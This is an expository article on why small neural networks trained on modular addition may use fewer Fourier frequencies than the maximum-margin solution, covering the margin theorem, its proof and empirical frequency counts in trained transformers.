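# Why networks trained on modular addition can differ from the maximum-margin solution

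## Modular addition, Fourier features and margins

Modular addition adds two whole numbers a and b and takes the remainder after division by a fixed whole number p, called the modulus. This remainder is written (a+b) mod p. For example, (3+6) mod 7 = 2. The possible remainders 0, 1, ..., p−1 are called the residues mod p.

Since about 2022, researchers have trained small neural networks on modular addition to study what networks learn and why. The task is small enough to write out in full, and the networks find a solution based on Fourier analysis that researchers can read from the weights.

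### The task and its table

The network receives a and b, each of which can take p values, and has to predict (a+b) mod p. The full dataset is therefore a table of p² examples, which is 49 for p = 7 and 12,769 for p = 113. Each residue is encoded as a separate symbol, with nothing to mark it as a number. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compared training on part of such a table to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

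Many experiments train on part of the table and test on the rest, while others train on all p² pairs. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) mostly train on all pairs because this makes training more stable and the result easier to interpret. Either way, the network outputs p numbers, called logits, one for each candidate answer c. The prediction is the candidate with the largest logit. Below, p is an odd prime unless stated otherwise.

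### Winding the residues round a circle

We can place the seven residues mod 7 at equal distances around a circle, like hours on a clock face. Each step from one residue to the next is a seventh of a turn, so adding b means rotating by b steps, and sums that differ by a multiple of 7 land on the same point. This arrangement has frequency 1. At frequency 2, each step is two sevenths of a turn, so going from 0 through 6 and back to 0 takes two full turns. In general, for residues mod p, frequency k places x at the angle 2πkx/p, with coordinates cos(2πkx/p) and sin(2πkx/p).

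Because p is prime, no two residues land on the same spot. With p = 12 and k = 2, for example, the hours 1 and 7 would coincide. Frequencies k and p−k wind in opposite directions but have the same cosine, so the whole numbers from 1 to (p−1)/2 cover all the frequencies, which gives three for p = 7 and 56 for p = 113. Weights or activations that follow these waves are called Fourier features.

Numbers a and b can be added on a circle by adding their angles. Subtracting the angle of a candidate answer c and taking the cosine of the result gives cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). This cosine equals 1 only when k(a+b−c) is a multiple of p. Since p is prime and k is a positive integer smaller than p, that happens only when c = (a+b) mod p, so every other candidate scores less than 1. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) identify this fact as the foundation of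 the algorithm that trained networks use.

Take a = 3 and b = 6 with p = 7, where the right answer is 2. The candidates score as follows.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Average of k = 1 and 2 | Average of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.56 | −0.17 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.14 | −0.17 |

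Any single frequency gives the right answer, with a score 0.38 above the closest wrong candidates. Those candidates vary with the frequency, and are 1 and 3 at k = 1 but 5 and 6 at k = 2. Averaging those two frequencies leaves the correct answer's score at 1 and lowers the highest wrong score to 0.20, for a lead of 0.80. Averaging all three raises the lead to 1.17 and gives every wrong candidate the same score.

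For every odd prime p, the cosines at frequencies 1 to (p−1)/2 have the same sum for every wrong candidate. Over k = 0, 1, ..., p−1, the cosines for a wrong candidate add up to zero. The k = 0 term is 1 and the other terms come in equal pairs, so the frequencies from 1 to (p−1)/2, which include one from each pair, add up to −1/2.

With a single frequency, the correct answer's lead over the best wrong candidate is much smaller at larger p. For p = 113, the best wrong candidate scores cos(2π/113), about 0.9985, which leaves a lead of 0.0015. Choosing another k only changes which wrong candidates come close. Combining several frequencies widens the lead, because their waves reinforce one another at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found this interference in trained transformers in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*.

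### The networks

The simplest design is the one-hot network. It represents a as a list of p numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in position a, does the same for b, and feeds both lists straight into a single hidden layer. A hidden neuron has one weight u_a for each possible a and one weight v_b for each possible b, so what it receives is just u_a + v_b. It applies an activation function to this sum and adds the result, times an output weight w_c, to the logit of each candidate c. With squared activation the neuron's contribution is

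(u_a + v_b)² w_c.

With ReLU, the most common activation in such experiments, each neuron contributes max(0, u_a + v_b) w_c to the output for c. The network has no biases (constants added to a layer's sums), and with m neurons it has 3pm weights.

It may not be obvious that such a neuron can compute the cosine in the table. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, gave explicit weights that do it. Let u_a, v_b and w_c all be cosine waves of the same frequency k, with phases φ_u, φ_v and φ_w:

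- u_a = cos(2πka/p + φ_u)
- v_b = cos(2πkb/p + φ_v)
- w_c = cos(2πkc/p + φ_w)

Expanding the square produces the term 2u_a v_b, a product of two cosines that can be rewritten as a sum of two cosines, one of which depends on a+b. Multiplying that cosine by w_c yields, among other terms, half of cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p + φ_u + φ_v − φ_w). If φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, the phases cancel and leave the desired cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). The unwanted terms keep a phase that differs from neuron to neuron, so they tend to cancel when many neurons share a frequency. Gromov's construction uses all the frequencies, and its logits approach a single spike at the right answer as the network gets wider. The same weights also work with ReLU, but reaching 100% accuracy then takes more neurons.

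A second design puts a learned embedding before the hidden layer, so the neurons receive a trainable vector for each residue instead of a one-hot list. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained such networks at p = 59, some with attention and some without. The embedding matters for counting frequencies because all the neurons share the same vectors, and a frequency missing from those vectors is unavailable to every neuron. In a one-hot network, each neuron has its own u and v and can learn any frequency independently of the others.

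The third design is a one-layer transformer, a small version of the networks behind language models. Nanda and colleagues gave theirs the three symbols a, b and "=" and read the answer at the last position. The network turns each symbol into an embedding vector of length 128, an attention layer with four heads moves information between the positions, and a ReLU layer of 512 neurons processes the result. In the trained network, Nanda and colleagues found sines and cosines of a and b in the embedding. The attention and ReLU layers combined these into sines and cosines of the sum, and the output weights compared those with each c.

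The attention-free networks that Zhong and colleagues examined compute the sum slightly differently. Their logit at frequency k carries an extra factor |cos(πk(a−b)/p)|, so their outputs are more confident for some pairs (a, b) than for others. A second frequency also helps these networks by covering the pairs where the factor is close to zero. Both procedures still start from waves on the residues, so we can count the frequencies that either one uses.

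### Margin and homogeneity

The margin of a network is the correct label's logit minus the largest wrong logit, taken at the input in the dataset where this difference is smallest. A positive margin means the network gets every example right. If the averages in the table above were a network's logits, its margin would be 0.38 with one frequency, 0.80 with two and 1.17 with three. These logits depend only on a+b−c, so the difference is the same for every input.

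As it stands the margin is a poor measure for comparing networks, because anyone can raise it by making the weights bigger. Multiply all the weights of a squared-activation neuron by λ > 0:

(λu_a + λv_b)² (λw_c) = λ³ (u_a + v_b)² w_c.

Doubling the weights of the one-hot squared network multiplies every logit, and the margin, by 2^3 = 8 without changing any prediction. A network f with weights θ has homogeneity degree ν if f(λθ) = λ^ν f(θ) for every input and every λ > 0. The one-hot squared network has degree 3 and its ReLU counterpart has degree 2, because scaling ReLU's input by λ scales its output by λ. A learned embedding contributes another factor of λ before the activation, which raises the degrees to 5 and 3 respectively. A transformer with ordinary attention has no homogeneity degree, because larger weights also change how its attention is distributed over the positions.

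The normalized margin removes the effect of scale. It is the margin after the weights are rescaled to norm 1, or equivalently the margin divided by ‖θ‖^ν. The usual norm is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, but other norms are possible and may change which of two networks has the larger normalized margin.

A maximum-margin network has the largest possible normalized margin. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, express this goal as finding the network with the smallest norm among those whose margin is at least 1. The two versions are equivalent because scaling a network with normalized margin γ to a margin of 1 gives it a norm of γ^(−1/ν), which decreases as γ increases.

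### Training

Cross-entropy is the usual training loss for classification. For an example with correct label y and logits f_c, it equals log Σ_c exp(f_c) − f_y. This is always positive and decreases as the correct logit increases relative to the others, so training continues even after the network classifies every example correctly. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that such a network can still have any loss between 0 and log p, the loss of a uniform guess.

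Gradient descent lowers the loss by moving the weights in small steps, each in the direction opposite the gradient. Gradient flow is the idealized limit in which the steps are infinitely small and the weights follow a smooth path. Theorems are easier to prove in this limit.

Weight decay shrinks all the weights by a fixed fraction at every step. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that, under plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared L2 norm to the loss. The two differ under Adam, an optimizer that rescales the gradient for each weight separately. Cross-entropy favors large logits and the penalty discourages large weights, so there is at least an informal reason to expect a large margin relative to the norm of the weights.

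Theorems about whether training reaches the largest margin are stated in terms of Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) points. A KKT point of a constrained minimization problem satisfies all the constraints, and the gradient of the objective at that point is a combination of the constraints' gradients. For constraints of the form g ≥ 0, the coefficients in this combination, called multipliers, must not be negative, and the multiplier is zero for any constraint where g > 0. Roughly, no small move from a KKT point improves the objective to first order without violating a constraint.

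A one-variable example is the problem of minimizing x²/2 subject to (x−1)(x+2) ≥ 0, which allows x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −2. At x = 1, the derivative of the objective is 1 and that of the constraint is 3, so the multiplier is 1/3. At x = −2, the derivatives are −2 and −3, so the multiplier is 2/3. Both are KKT points, but the objective is 1/2 at the first and 2 at the second. A search that starts at x = −5 and moves downhill stops at −2 and misses the better solution at x = 1, because the constraint excludes the points in between.

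A KKT point need not be even a local optimum. Without constraints, the KKT conditions only require a zero derivative, and x³ has a zero derivative at x = 0, which is not a local minimum because x³ is lower to the left. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) make the same comparison with a zero gradient in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*. Lyu and Li note that a KKT point of the margin problem is always a global optimum for linear models, but this is not guaranteed for networks with hidden layers.

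Power and colleagues gave the name "grokking" to a delayed jump in generalization, in which a network fits its training examples early but stays near chance on held-out examples for a long time before reaching near-perfect accuracy on them. In their best-known example, division mod 97 with half the table used for training, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps, while held-out accuracy took close to a million steps to reach that level.

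### Five frequencies or fifty-six

Morwani and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide one-hot network with squared activation uses all (p−1)/2 frequencies if it has the largest possible margin for a particular norm. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues had 56 frequencies available (p = 113) but relied on five, which they called its key frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Yet He and colleagues trained a one-hot ReLU network at p = 23 that used all 11.

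The transformer has a different architecture from the network in the theorem, was trained with weight decay rather than a penalty on the theorem's norm, and was trained on only 30% of the table. One or more of these differences may account for the missing 51 frequencies.

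## The theorem that the maximum-margin network uses every frequency

A trained network can leave out most of the frequencies that a maximum-margin network needs. To understand how, we have to know the theorem's exact conditions and how much each omitted frequency reduces the margin.

### What the theorem states

The theorem concerns the one-hot network with squared activation, in which each neuron adds (u_a + v_b)² w_c to the logit of candidate c. Morwani and colleagues assume that:

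- p is a prime greater than 2;
- the network has no biases and at least 4(p−1) neurons;
- the dataset is the full table of p² pairs;
- the normalized margin uses the L2,3 norm.

To compute the L2,3 norm, we take the L2 norm of each neuron's 3p weights, cube these norms, add the cubes and take the cube root. A network of two neurons with norms 3 and 4 has an L2,3 norm of (27 + 64)^(1/3), or about 4.50, and an ordinary L2 norm of 5.

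Under these conditions, the largest possible normalized margin is

γ* = √(2/27) / (p^(1/2) (p−1)).

This is about 0.017 for p = 7 and 0.00023 for p = 113. The values are small because a network of norm 1 has very small weights, so they are mainly useful for comparing networks at the same p.

In every network that reaches γ*, the u, v and w of each neuron with nonzero weights are cosine waves of the same frequency and amplitude, with φ_u + φ_v = φ_w, which is the form Gromov used. Every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 also appears in at least one neuron of the network.

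The theorem shows that no other kind of weights does as well by this measure as the kind Gromov constructed. It describes the best network, not necessarily the one training produces, although Morwani and colleagues came close to γ* when they trained with a penalty on the L2,3 norm.

### A network and a distribution that certify each other

The margin is awkward to maximize directly because it is the minimum, over all inputs, of the correct answer's score minus the highest score of any wrong answer. Morwani and colleagues instead guess the best network and then prove that the guess is right.

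Their proof uses what they call a certificate pair: a network θ* of norm 1 and a probability distribution q* over the examples. For any network, we can average the margins on individual examples, with q* as the weights. The pair has to meet two requirements:

- no network of norm at most 1 has a larger q*-average than θ*;
- q* gives weight only to examples on which θ* has its smallest margin.

Any other network of norm at most 1 has a margin no larger than its q*-average, because the margin is its worst case. That average is at most the q*-average of θ*, which equals the margin of θ* by the second requirement. So no other network of norm at most 1 has a larger margin than θ*.

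Because the addition table is highly symmetric, the natural guess for q* is the uniform distribution over all p² pairs. If q* is uniform, the network θ* must have the same margin on every pair.

The margin still does not split into one part per neuron. Each logit is a sum over neurons, but which wrong logit is largest depends on all the neurons together. Morwani and colleagues therefore replace the largest wrong logit with a weighted average of the wrong logits, and call the result the class-weighted margin. For modular addition, they give all p−1 wrong logits equal weight. An average never exceeds the largest value, so the class-weighted margin is at least as large as the ordinary one. With equal weights, the two margins are equal exactly when all the wrong logits are equal.

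In the earlier example with p = 7, the average wrong score is −0.17 whether we use frequency 1 alone, frequencies 1 and 2, or all three, so the class-weighted lead is always 1.17. The lead over the best wrong candidate is 0.38 with frequency 1, 0.80 with frequencies 1 and 2, and 1.17 with all three, so the two leads are equal only when we use every frequency.

### Why each neuron keeps to one frequency

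Which single neuron, with L2 norm 1, has the largest class-weighted margin on average over the table? The answer comes from the discrete Fourier transform of the neuron's weights,

û(j) = Σ_a u_a e^(−2πija/p), for j = 0, 1, ..., p−1,

where i is the imaginary unit, with v̂ and ŵ defined in the same way. The absolute value of û(j) measures how strongly wave j is present in u, and its angle gives the phase. As before, j and p−j (also written −j) count as one frequency.

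Adding a constant to every w_c raises all the logits equally and leaves the margin unchanged, so we can assume that w sums to zero. Expanding the square gives u_a² w_c, v_b² w_c and 2u_a v_b w_c. At the correct answer, c = a+b, the first term averages to zero because, for a fixed a, the sum a+b runs through all the residues as b does. The second term averages to zero in the same way, and both also do so at any wrong answer a fixed distance from a+b. This step uses the full table, because with pairs missing, a+b no longer covers every residue equally.

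Only the product 2u_a v_b w_c remains. If we write each factor as a sum of waves, the average over all pairs is zero except where u and v contribute the same wave j and w contributes wave −j. The neuron's average class-weighted margin comes out as

(2 / ((p−1)p²)) Σ_{j≠0} û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j).

A wave therefore helps only if it is present in all three lists of weights. Grouping j with −j, each frequency k contributes a multiple of

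|û(k)| |v̂(k)| |ŵ(k)| cos(φ_u + φ_v − φ_w).

The cosine is largest when φ_u + φ_v = φ_w. The norm constraint fixes the sum of the squares of the three strengths, so their product is largest when they are equal.

The last step is to divide the neuron's norm among the frequencies. If frequency k has a share s_k of the squared norm, its contribution is proportional to s_k^(3/2), because it is a product of three strengths that each grow like the square root of s_k. Relative to the total from a single frequency, n equal shares give 1/√n, or about 0.71 for two frequencies. The best neuron therefore puts its whole norm into one frequency. Its average class-weighted margin is exactly γ*, whichever frequency it uses.

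### Combining neurons, and the reason for the exponent 3

The network has homogeneity degree 3, so a neuron of norm r contributes r³ times as much as the same neuron rescaled to norm 1. In a network of L2,3 norm 1, these factors r³ add up to 1. The network's average class-weighted margin is therefore a weighted average of the values for its rescaled neurons, none of which exceeds γ*. The average equals γ* whenever all the neurons have the optimal form, however the norm is divided among them.

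This freedom is the reason for the exponent 3. Morwani and colleagues remark that the same analysis gives the best neuron norms for other exponents, but without the flexibility to build a suitable θ*. With exponent 2, the ordinary L2 norm, the squares r² add up to at most 1, and the sum of the cubes is largest when one neuron has the entire norm. But a single squared neuron multiplies a fixed list w by a nonnegative number, so the same answer scores highest for every input. That neuron cannot serve as θ*, and without a θ* the uniform distribution no longer certifies the maximum margin. The exponent 3 is used because it makes the proof work, and the proof leaves open what the maximum-margin network looks like under the L2 norm.

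With exponent 3, we can choose frequencies and phases so that all the wrong logits tie. Write A = 2πka/p, B = 2πkb/p and C = 2πkc/p. Then

cos(A+B−C) = cos A cos B cos C − sin A sin B cos C + sin A cos B sin C + cos A sin B sin C.

Two neurons produce each of these four products. For example,

(cos A + cos B)² cos C − (cos A − cos B)² cos C = 4 cos A cos B cos C.

Each frequency therefore takes eight neurons, so (p−1)/2 frequencies take 4(p−1), which explains the width condition. The network needs 24 neurons for p = 7 and 448 for p = 113. When all the frequencies have equal strength, their cosines add up to the same value at every wrong answer, as in the p = 7 table. All the wrong logits are then equal, and every pair (a, b) has the same margin, as the certificate requires.

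Eight neurons per frequency are enough but not necessary. A direct calculation shows that six neurons of equal norm also cancel every unwanted term if neuron n has φ_u = 2πn/3, φ_v = −πn/3 and φ_w = πn/3 for n = 0, 1, ..., 5. A width of 3(p−1) is therefore enough to reach γ*.

### Why no frequency can be missing

We now have one maximum-margin network that uses every frequency, but another might reach γ* without using all of them. Morwani and colleagues rule this out by deriving what the logits of any maximum-margin network must be.

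The network's margin is at most its average margin over the table, which is at most its average class-weighted margin, which is at most γ*. If the first of these quantities equals γ*, they all do. Every pair (a, b) must then have margin exactly γ*, and all the wrong logits must tie on every pair. So the logits have the form

f_c(a, b) = F(a, b) + γ* · [1 if c = (a+b) mod p, otherwise 0],

where F(a, b) is the common level of the wrong logits on that pair.

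We can take the Fourier transform of this in a, b and c. The spike at c = (a+b) mod p has a component of size γ*p² at (j, j, −j) for every j. The term F(a, b) does not depend on c, so it has no component there unless j = 0. The components at nonzero j must therefore come from individual neurons.

A neuron with frequency k contributes to only a few Fourier components. Its term u_a² w_c does not depend on b, so the components of that term have frequency 0 in b. Likewise, the components of v_b² w_c have frequency 0 in a. The remaining term, 2u_a v_b w_c, has components only where all three frequencies are k or −k. For nonzero j, the component at (j, j, −j) can therefore come only from neurons with frequency j. A network without such neurons cannot produce the spike, so it cannot reach γ*.

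The same comparison shows that a maximum-margin network uses all the frequencies at equal strength, a fact not included in the theorem. The spike contains every wave in equal measure, so the sum of the neurons' cubed norms must be the same for every frequency.

### More inputs and other groups

The result also holds for longer sums. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extend it to a sum of n numbers mod p. They raise each neuron's input to the power n instead of squaring it, which gives homogeneity degree n+1, and they use the L2,n+1 norm to match. The largest normalized margin becomes

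2(n!) / ((2n+2)^((n+1)/2) (p−1) p^((n−1)/2)),

which agrees with γ* when n = 2. Each neuron again has one frequency, and every frequency again appears.

The sufficient width for a sum of n numbers is 2^(2n−2)(p−1). The cosine of a sum of n angles minus C expands into 2^n products, and each product takes 2^(n−1) neurons. Each additional number therefore multiplies the width by four, from 4(p−1) for two numbers to 16(p−1) for three. Li and colleagues note that this bound may not be the tightest.

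The claim that the maximum-margin network uses every frequency holds less generally for operations other than addition. Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with an associative, reversible operation. Another is the set of all reorderings of five objects, where the operation applies one reordering after another. For such groups, irreducible representations take the place of frequencies. These are ways of writing the group's elements as matrices that cannot be broken into smaller independent blocks. The trivial representation, which sends every element to 1, is excluded.

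Morwani and colleagues prove that, for groups whose representations use real numbers, a maximum-margin network uses every nontrivial representation if the representations' sizes and traces satisfy a certain condition. This condition holds for the groups of reorderings of up to five objects.

In other groups, the maximum-margin network may use only a subset of the representations, and only some of the wrong answers may tie, because representations come in different sizes. With equal weights on the wrong answers, the one-dimensional sign representation, which only separates odd from even reorderings, would give the best neurons, although it cannot solve the task alone. The proof has to weight the wrong answers unequally to make all the representations equally good, and in some groups this would take negative weights. Modular addition avoids this problem because multiplying every residue by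 a suitable number turns any frequency into any other, so all its frequencies are alike.

### The price of a missing frequency

A network that lacks a frequency has less than the maximum margin. The theorem does not give the difference, but we can calculate it from the eight-neuron construction.

Let K be a set of frequencies, and build the eight neurons for each k in K, all with the same norm. If the network has L2,3 norm 1, its logit for candidate c is

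(C_p / |K|) Σ_{k in K} cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p),

where |K| is the number of frequencies in K and C_p depends only on p. The division by |K| appears because the cubed norms have to add up to 1, so each additional frequency leaves less for the others. Let d be the difference between a+b and a wrong candidate. The correct answer's lead over that candidate is C_p/|K| times the sum of 1 − cos(2πkd/p) over K, and the margin is the smallest such lead. With all the frequencies, the average of 1 − cos(2πkd/p) is p/(p−1) for every d. Dividing by this maximum gives the relative margin:

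R(K) = ((p−1)/p) · (1/|K|) · min over d ≠ 0 of Σ_{k in K} (1 − cos(2πkd/p)).

For p = 7, R is about 0.32 for {1}, 0.69 for {1, 2} and 1 for {1, 2, 3}. Unequal strengths can give an incomplete set a larger relative margin. Giving frequency 2 about 64% of the total strength raises the relative margin of {1, 2} to 0.79, still well below 1.

At p = 113, the same formula gives the following values. The last column is the L2,3 norm a network needs to match the margin of the full set at norm 1. It equals R^(−1/3) because the margin grows with the cube of the norm.

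| Frequencies used at p = 113 | R(K) | Norm for the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 1 | 1 |
| Any 55 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 | 0.48 | 1.28 |
| Any one | 0.0015 | 8.7 |

The five frequencies in the third row are the key frequencies of Nanda and colleagues' transformer. A one-hot squared network could drop the other 51 of the 56 frequencies and keep almost half of the maximum margin. Weights 28% larger would make up the difference. A training process that favors large margins without reaching the exact maximum could therefore easily leave many frequencies out. The calculation does not give the margin of Nanda and colleagues' transformer, which has a different architecture and uses its frequencies at unequal strengths.

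Even a lookup table has a much larger margin than a network that uses a single frequency. Morwani and colleagues describe a network with two neurons for each pair (a, b), which together output the right answer for that pair and nothing for any other. Its weights have no preferred frequency. If we rescale them so that all the nonzero weights have equal size, the relative margin is √2(p−1)/p^(3/2), or about 0.13 for p = 113. This is about 86 times the margin of the single-frequency network, but far below the 0.48 of the five-frequency network. So Fourier features give a larger margin than a lookup table only when the network combines several frequencies.

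How many frequencies does it take in general? McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, estimate this for frequencies drawn at random. They model the logits as a plain sum of cosines, one for each of M frequencies, so the correct answer scores M. They then ask when every wrong answer scores lower by more than δM, where δ is a fixed gap per frequency between 0 and 1. According to their Theorem 4.7, this happens with probability at least ρ if

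M > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2−2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For p = 113, ρ = 0.5 and δ = 0.3, the right-hand side is 7.01, so eight frequencies are enough. With ρ = 0.5 and a smaller gap of δ = π/e³ (about 0.16), the condition becomes M > ln p, which five frequencies satisfy for p = 113.

The number grows only logarithmically with p because a wrong answer scores close to the correct one only if nearly all the waves are near their peaks at that answer. The chance of this falls exponentially with the number of random waves, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to p. The derivation approximates each cosine by a parabola near its peak and also approximates the volume of a high-dimensional ball. McCracken and colleagues call the result a heuristic, so the exact thresholds are less reliable than the logarithmic growth.

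McCracken and colleagues also present their theorem as recovering the result that the maximum-margin network uses every frequency, but they do not divide the logit margin by the weight norm. In their model each new frequency is added at full strength, so the margin can grow simply because the network has more weights. For the equal-strength network above, dividing by M corrects for this. A gap of δ per frequency then means a relative margin of at least δ(p−1)/p, and eight random frequencies at p = 113 have about an even chance of reaching roughly 0.30. The theorem gives a number of frequencies that is enough for a decent margin, but it does not show that the last few are necessary for the largest margin.

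He and colleagues measured how using fewer frequencies affects the loss rather than the margin. They set p = 23, which has 11 frequencies, and built networks by hand with 128 neurons of fixed scale. They then divided the same 128 neurons among fewer frequencies and, for each number of frequencies, averaged the cross-entropy over every possible set of that size.

| Number of frequencies | Average loss |
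|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 |
| 2 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.029 |
| 8 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 11 (all) | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

With eight frequencies, the standard deviation of the loss across the possible choices was 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, several times the average, so the loss depends heavily on which eight the network has. It also depends on the phases. When He and colleagues kept all 11 frequencies but confined the phases to the first fifth of the circle, the loss rose to 4.82 because the unwanted terms no longer canceled. A uniform guess among the 23 answers has a lower loss, 3.14.

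These losses cannot be converted directly into values of R(K). In the networks of He and colleagues, both inputs use the same weights, whereas the theorem lets u and v differ. With squared activation, sharing weights creates two extra peaks in the logits, at 2a mod p and 2b mod p, which remain even when the network has every frequency and perfectly balanced phases. The fixed scale also exaggerates the practical difference between the rows. Once a network classifies everything correctly, its loss falls roughly exponentially as its margin grows, so a moderate difference in margin becomes a difference of many orders of magnitude in loss. Training can enlarge the weights, so a network with four or eight frequencies can also reach a very small loss, but with a larger norm.

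## How many frequencies trained networks use

A network can drop most of its frequencies and still have a sizable margin. Some trained networks do this, while others keep every frequency. Two tests of the same network can give different counts, so we have to define what it means to use a frequency before comparing them.

### Reading the weights and deleting waves

Nanda and colleagues applied several tests to a single transformer. They had trained it for 40,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, using AdamW, the version of Adam that applies weight decay as a separate step.

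The first test is a Fourier transform of the embedding. Each of the 128 embedding coordinates has 113 values, one per residue, which the transform splits into waves of different frequencies. Combining the wave strengths across all coordinates gives one number for each of the 56 frequencies. In this transformer, only six of these numbers were clearly above zero.

The second test concerns the network's output. Multiplying the weight matrices that follow the ReLU layer gives a table of how strongly each neuron raises or lowers the score of each candidate answer c. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt this table from waves at the five key frequencies alone, with an error below 0.55% of the table's norm. So the sixth frequency is present in the embedding but has no noticeable role at the output.

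Most of the neurons in between respond mainly to one frequency each. For 433 of the 512, a single key frequency explains more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activation.

A frequency can be present in the weights without affecting the predictions, so Nanda and colleagues also used ablation, which means deliberately removing part of a network. They wrote the logits for all 113² pairs as a sum of waves in a and b, set chosen waves to zero and measured the loss again. Removing any one of the five key frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing any one of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, so the other waves were slightly harmful noise. Removing only the key frequencies from the ReLU layer's output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of a uniform guess among 113 answers.

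### Transformers with two to five key frequencies

The same transformer had three or four key frequencies in each of four runs from other random seeds. The last column below gives the relative margin R(K) of each set of key frequencies in a one-hot squared network, not the transformer's margin.

| Run (p = 113) | Key frequencies | R(K) |
|---|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 0.48 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 0.34 |
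| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 0.18 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 0.38 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 0.31 |

Although R(K) varies by a factor of more than two, all five transformers reached nearly the same test loss, between 2.0 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The run with three frequencies seems to have compensated with stronger waves. The largest wave Nanda and colleagues found in its ReLU layer had an amplitude of about 327, compared with about 67 in the main run.

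They also tried two-layer transformers, p = 53 and p = 109, and training sets of 40% to 90% of the table. In the 21 runs they list from these experiments, the networks used between two and five key frequencies, with an average of 3.7. Going from p = 53 to p = 109 roughly doubles the number of available frequencies, from 26 to 54, but the average number used rose only from 3.2 to 4.2.

Changing the regularizer had a larger effect. Six runs replaced weight decay with dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training. The three runs with a 20% dropout rate had eight or nine key frequencies, and the three with a 50% rate had between five and seven. Their embeddings were also no longer concentrated on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues suggest that these networks had not trained for long enough and that dropout forces a network to keep redundant parts. The number of key frequencies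 can therefore change while the architecture stays the same, although even nine is far below 56.

### Six frequencies in the embedding and three in the logits

Model A, the transformer without working attention that Zhong and colleagues studied, is an example of how the embedding and the output can differ. It has 512 hidden neurons and p = 59, so 29 frequencies are available. They trained it on 80% of the addition table, using AdamW with a weight decay of 2.

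To find its frequencies, they looked at the principal components of the embedding, the directions in which the vectors for different residues vary most. Plotting the components two at a time showed six circles, each with its own frequency. Yet removing three of the six circles lowered the accuracy only from 100% to 99.7%, while those three alone reached just 16.7%. By ablation, the network therefore depends mainly on three frequencies, 3, 15 and 17. (The authors label 15 as 44, which is 59 − 15.)

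The other three circles have twice the frequencies of the main ones. Modulo 59, doubling 3, 15 and 17 gives 6, 29 and 25, counting k and p−k as the same. A short calculation shows what these circles do. Averaging the embeddings of a and b on a circle of frequency 2k gives

cos(2πk(a−b)/p) · (cos(2πk(a+b)/p), sin(2πk(a+b)/p)).

The angle in the second factor contains k rather than 2k, because averaging two points on a circle halves the sum of their angles. If the output weights compare this vector with the point for c at frequency k and reverse the sign, the logit is

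−cos(2πk(a−b)/p) · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p).

A circle of frequency 2k in the embedding contributes a wave of frequency k to the logits. When Zhong and colleagues keep only one of these extra circles, this formula accounts for more than 97% of the variance in the logits. The contribution is most useful when a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the main circle, because the main circle gives only a weak signal there. The embedding contains six frequencies, but the logits contain only three.

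Accuracy also depends on how much of the embedding is removed. When Zhong and colleagues kept only the first six principal components, which they describe as three circles, Model A's accuracy fell to 91.4%, and with a single circle it was 32.8%. Their Model B, which has ordinary attention, kept 100% accuracy with its first six components.

Counting circles also works only when the circles are visible. Zhong and colleagues called an embedding circular if its first four principal components were, on average, at least 99.5% pure waves. Only 34% of their successful one-layer transformers met this threshold, and other embeddings looked like lines or looping curves. McCracken and colleagues later took the Fourier transform of each component separately and found that such loops appear when the two plotted components have different frequencies. A Fourier transform can find these frequencies even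 when the plot shows no circle.

### Where to draw the line

Even with a Fourier transform, the count depends on how strong a wave must be to be included. Nanda and colleagues counted the frequencies with "nontrivial coefficients" in the output weights. For one network, trained on 80% of the addition table, they found only two, 38 and 41. These explained 64% of the variance in the logits, while the frequencies listed for most other runs with weight decay explained more than 90%. Two is therefore probably too low a count for that network.

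An example from McCracken and colleagues shows how much the count can vary. The modulus is 91, which is not prime, but the counting problem is the same. The network has a learned embedding and four groups of neurons. In three of the groups, each neuron has one main frequency, which is 8, 25 or 35. The fourth group has only four neurons, and each mixes the frequencies 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42, with 42 the strongest.

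This network has eight frequencies if we count every one that appears, four if we count only the strongest in each group, and three if we also exclude the group whose deletion has little effect on accuracy. About a quarter of the networks in this set of experiments contained such mixed neurons. McCracken and colleagues counted them automatically, using a cutoff on the size of the Fourier components, and warned that the result was approximate.

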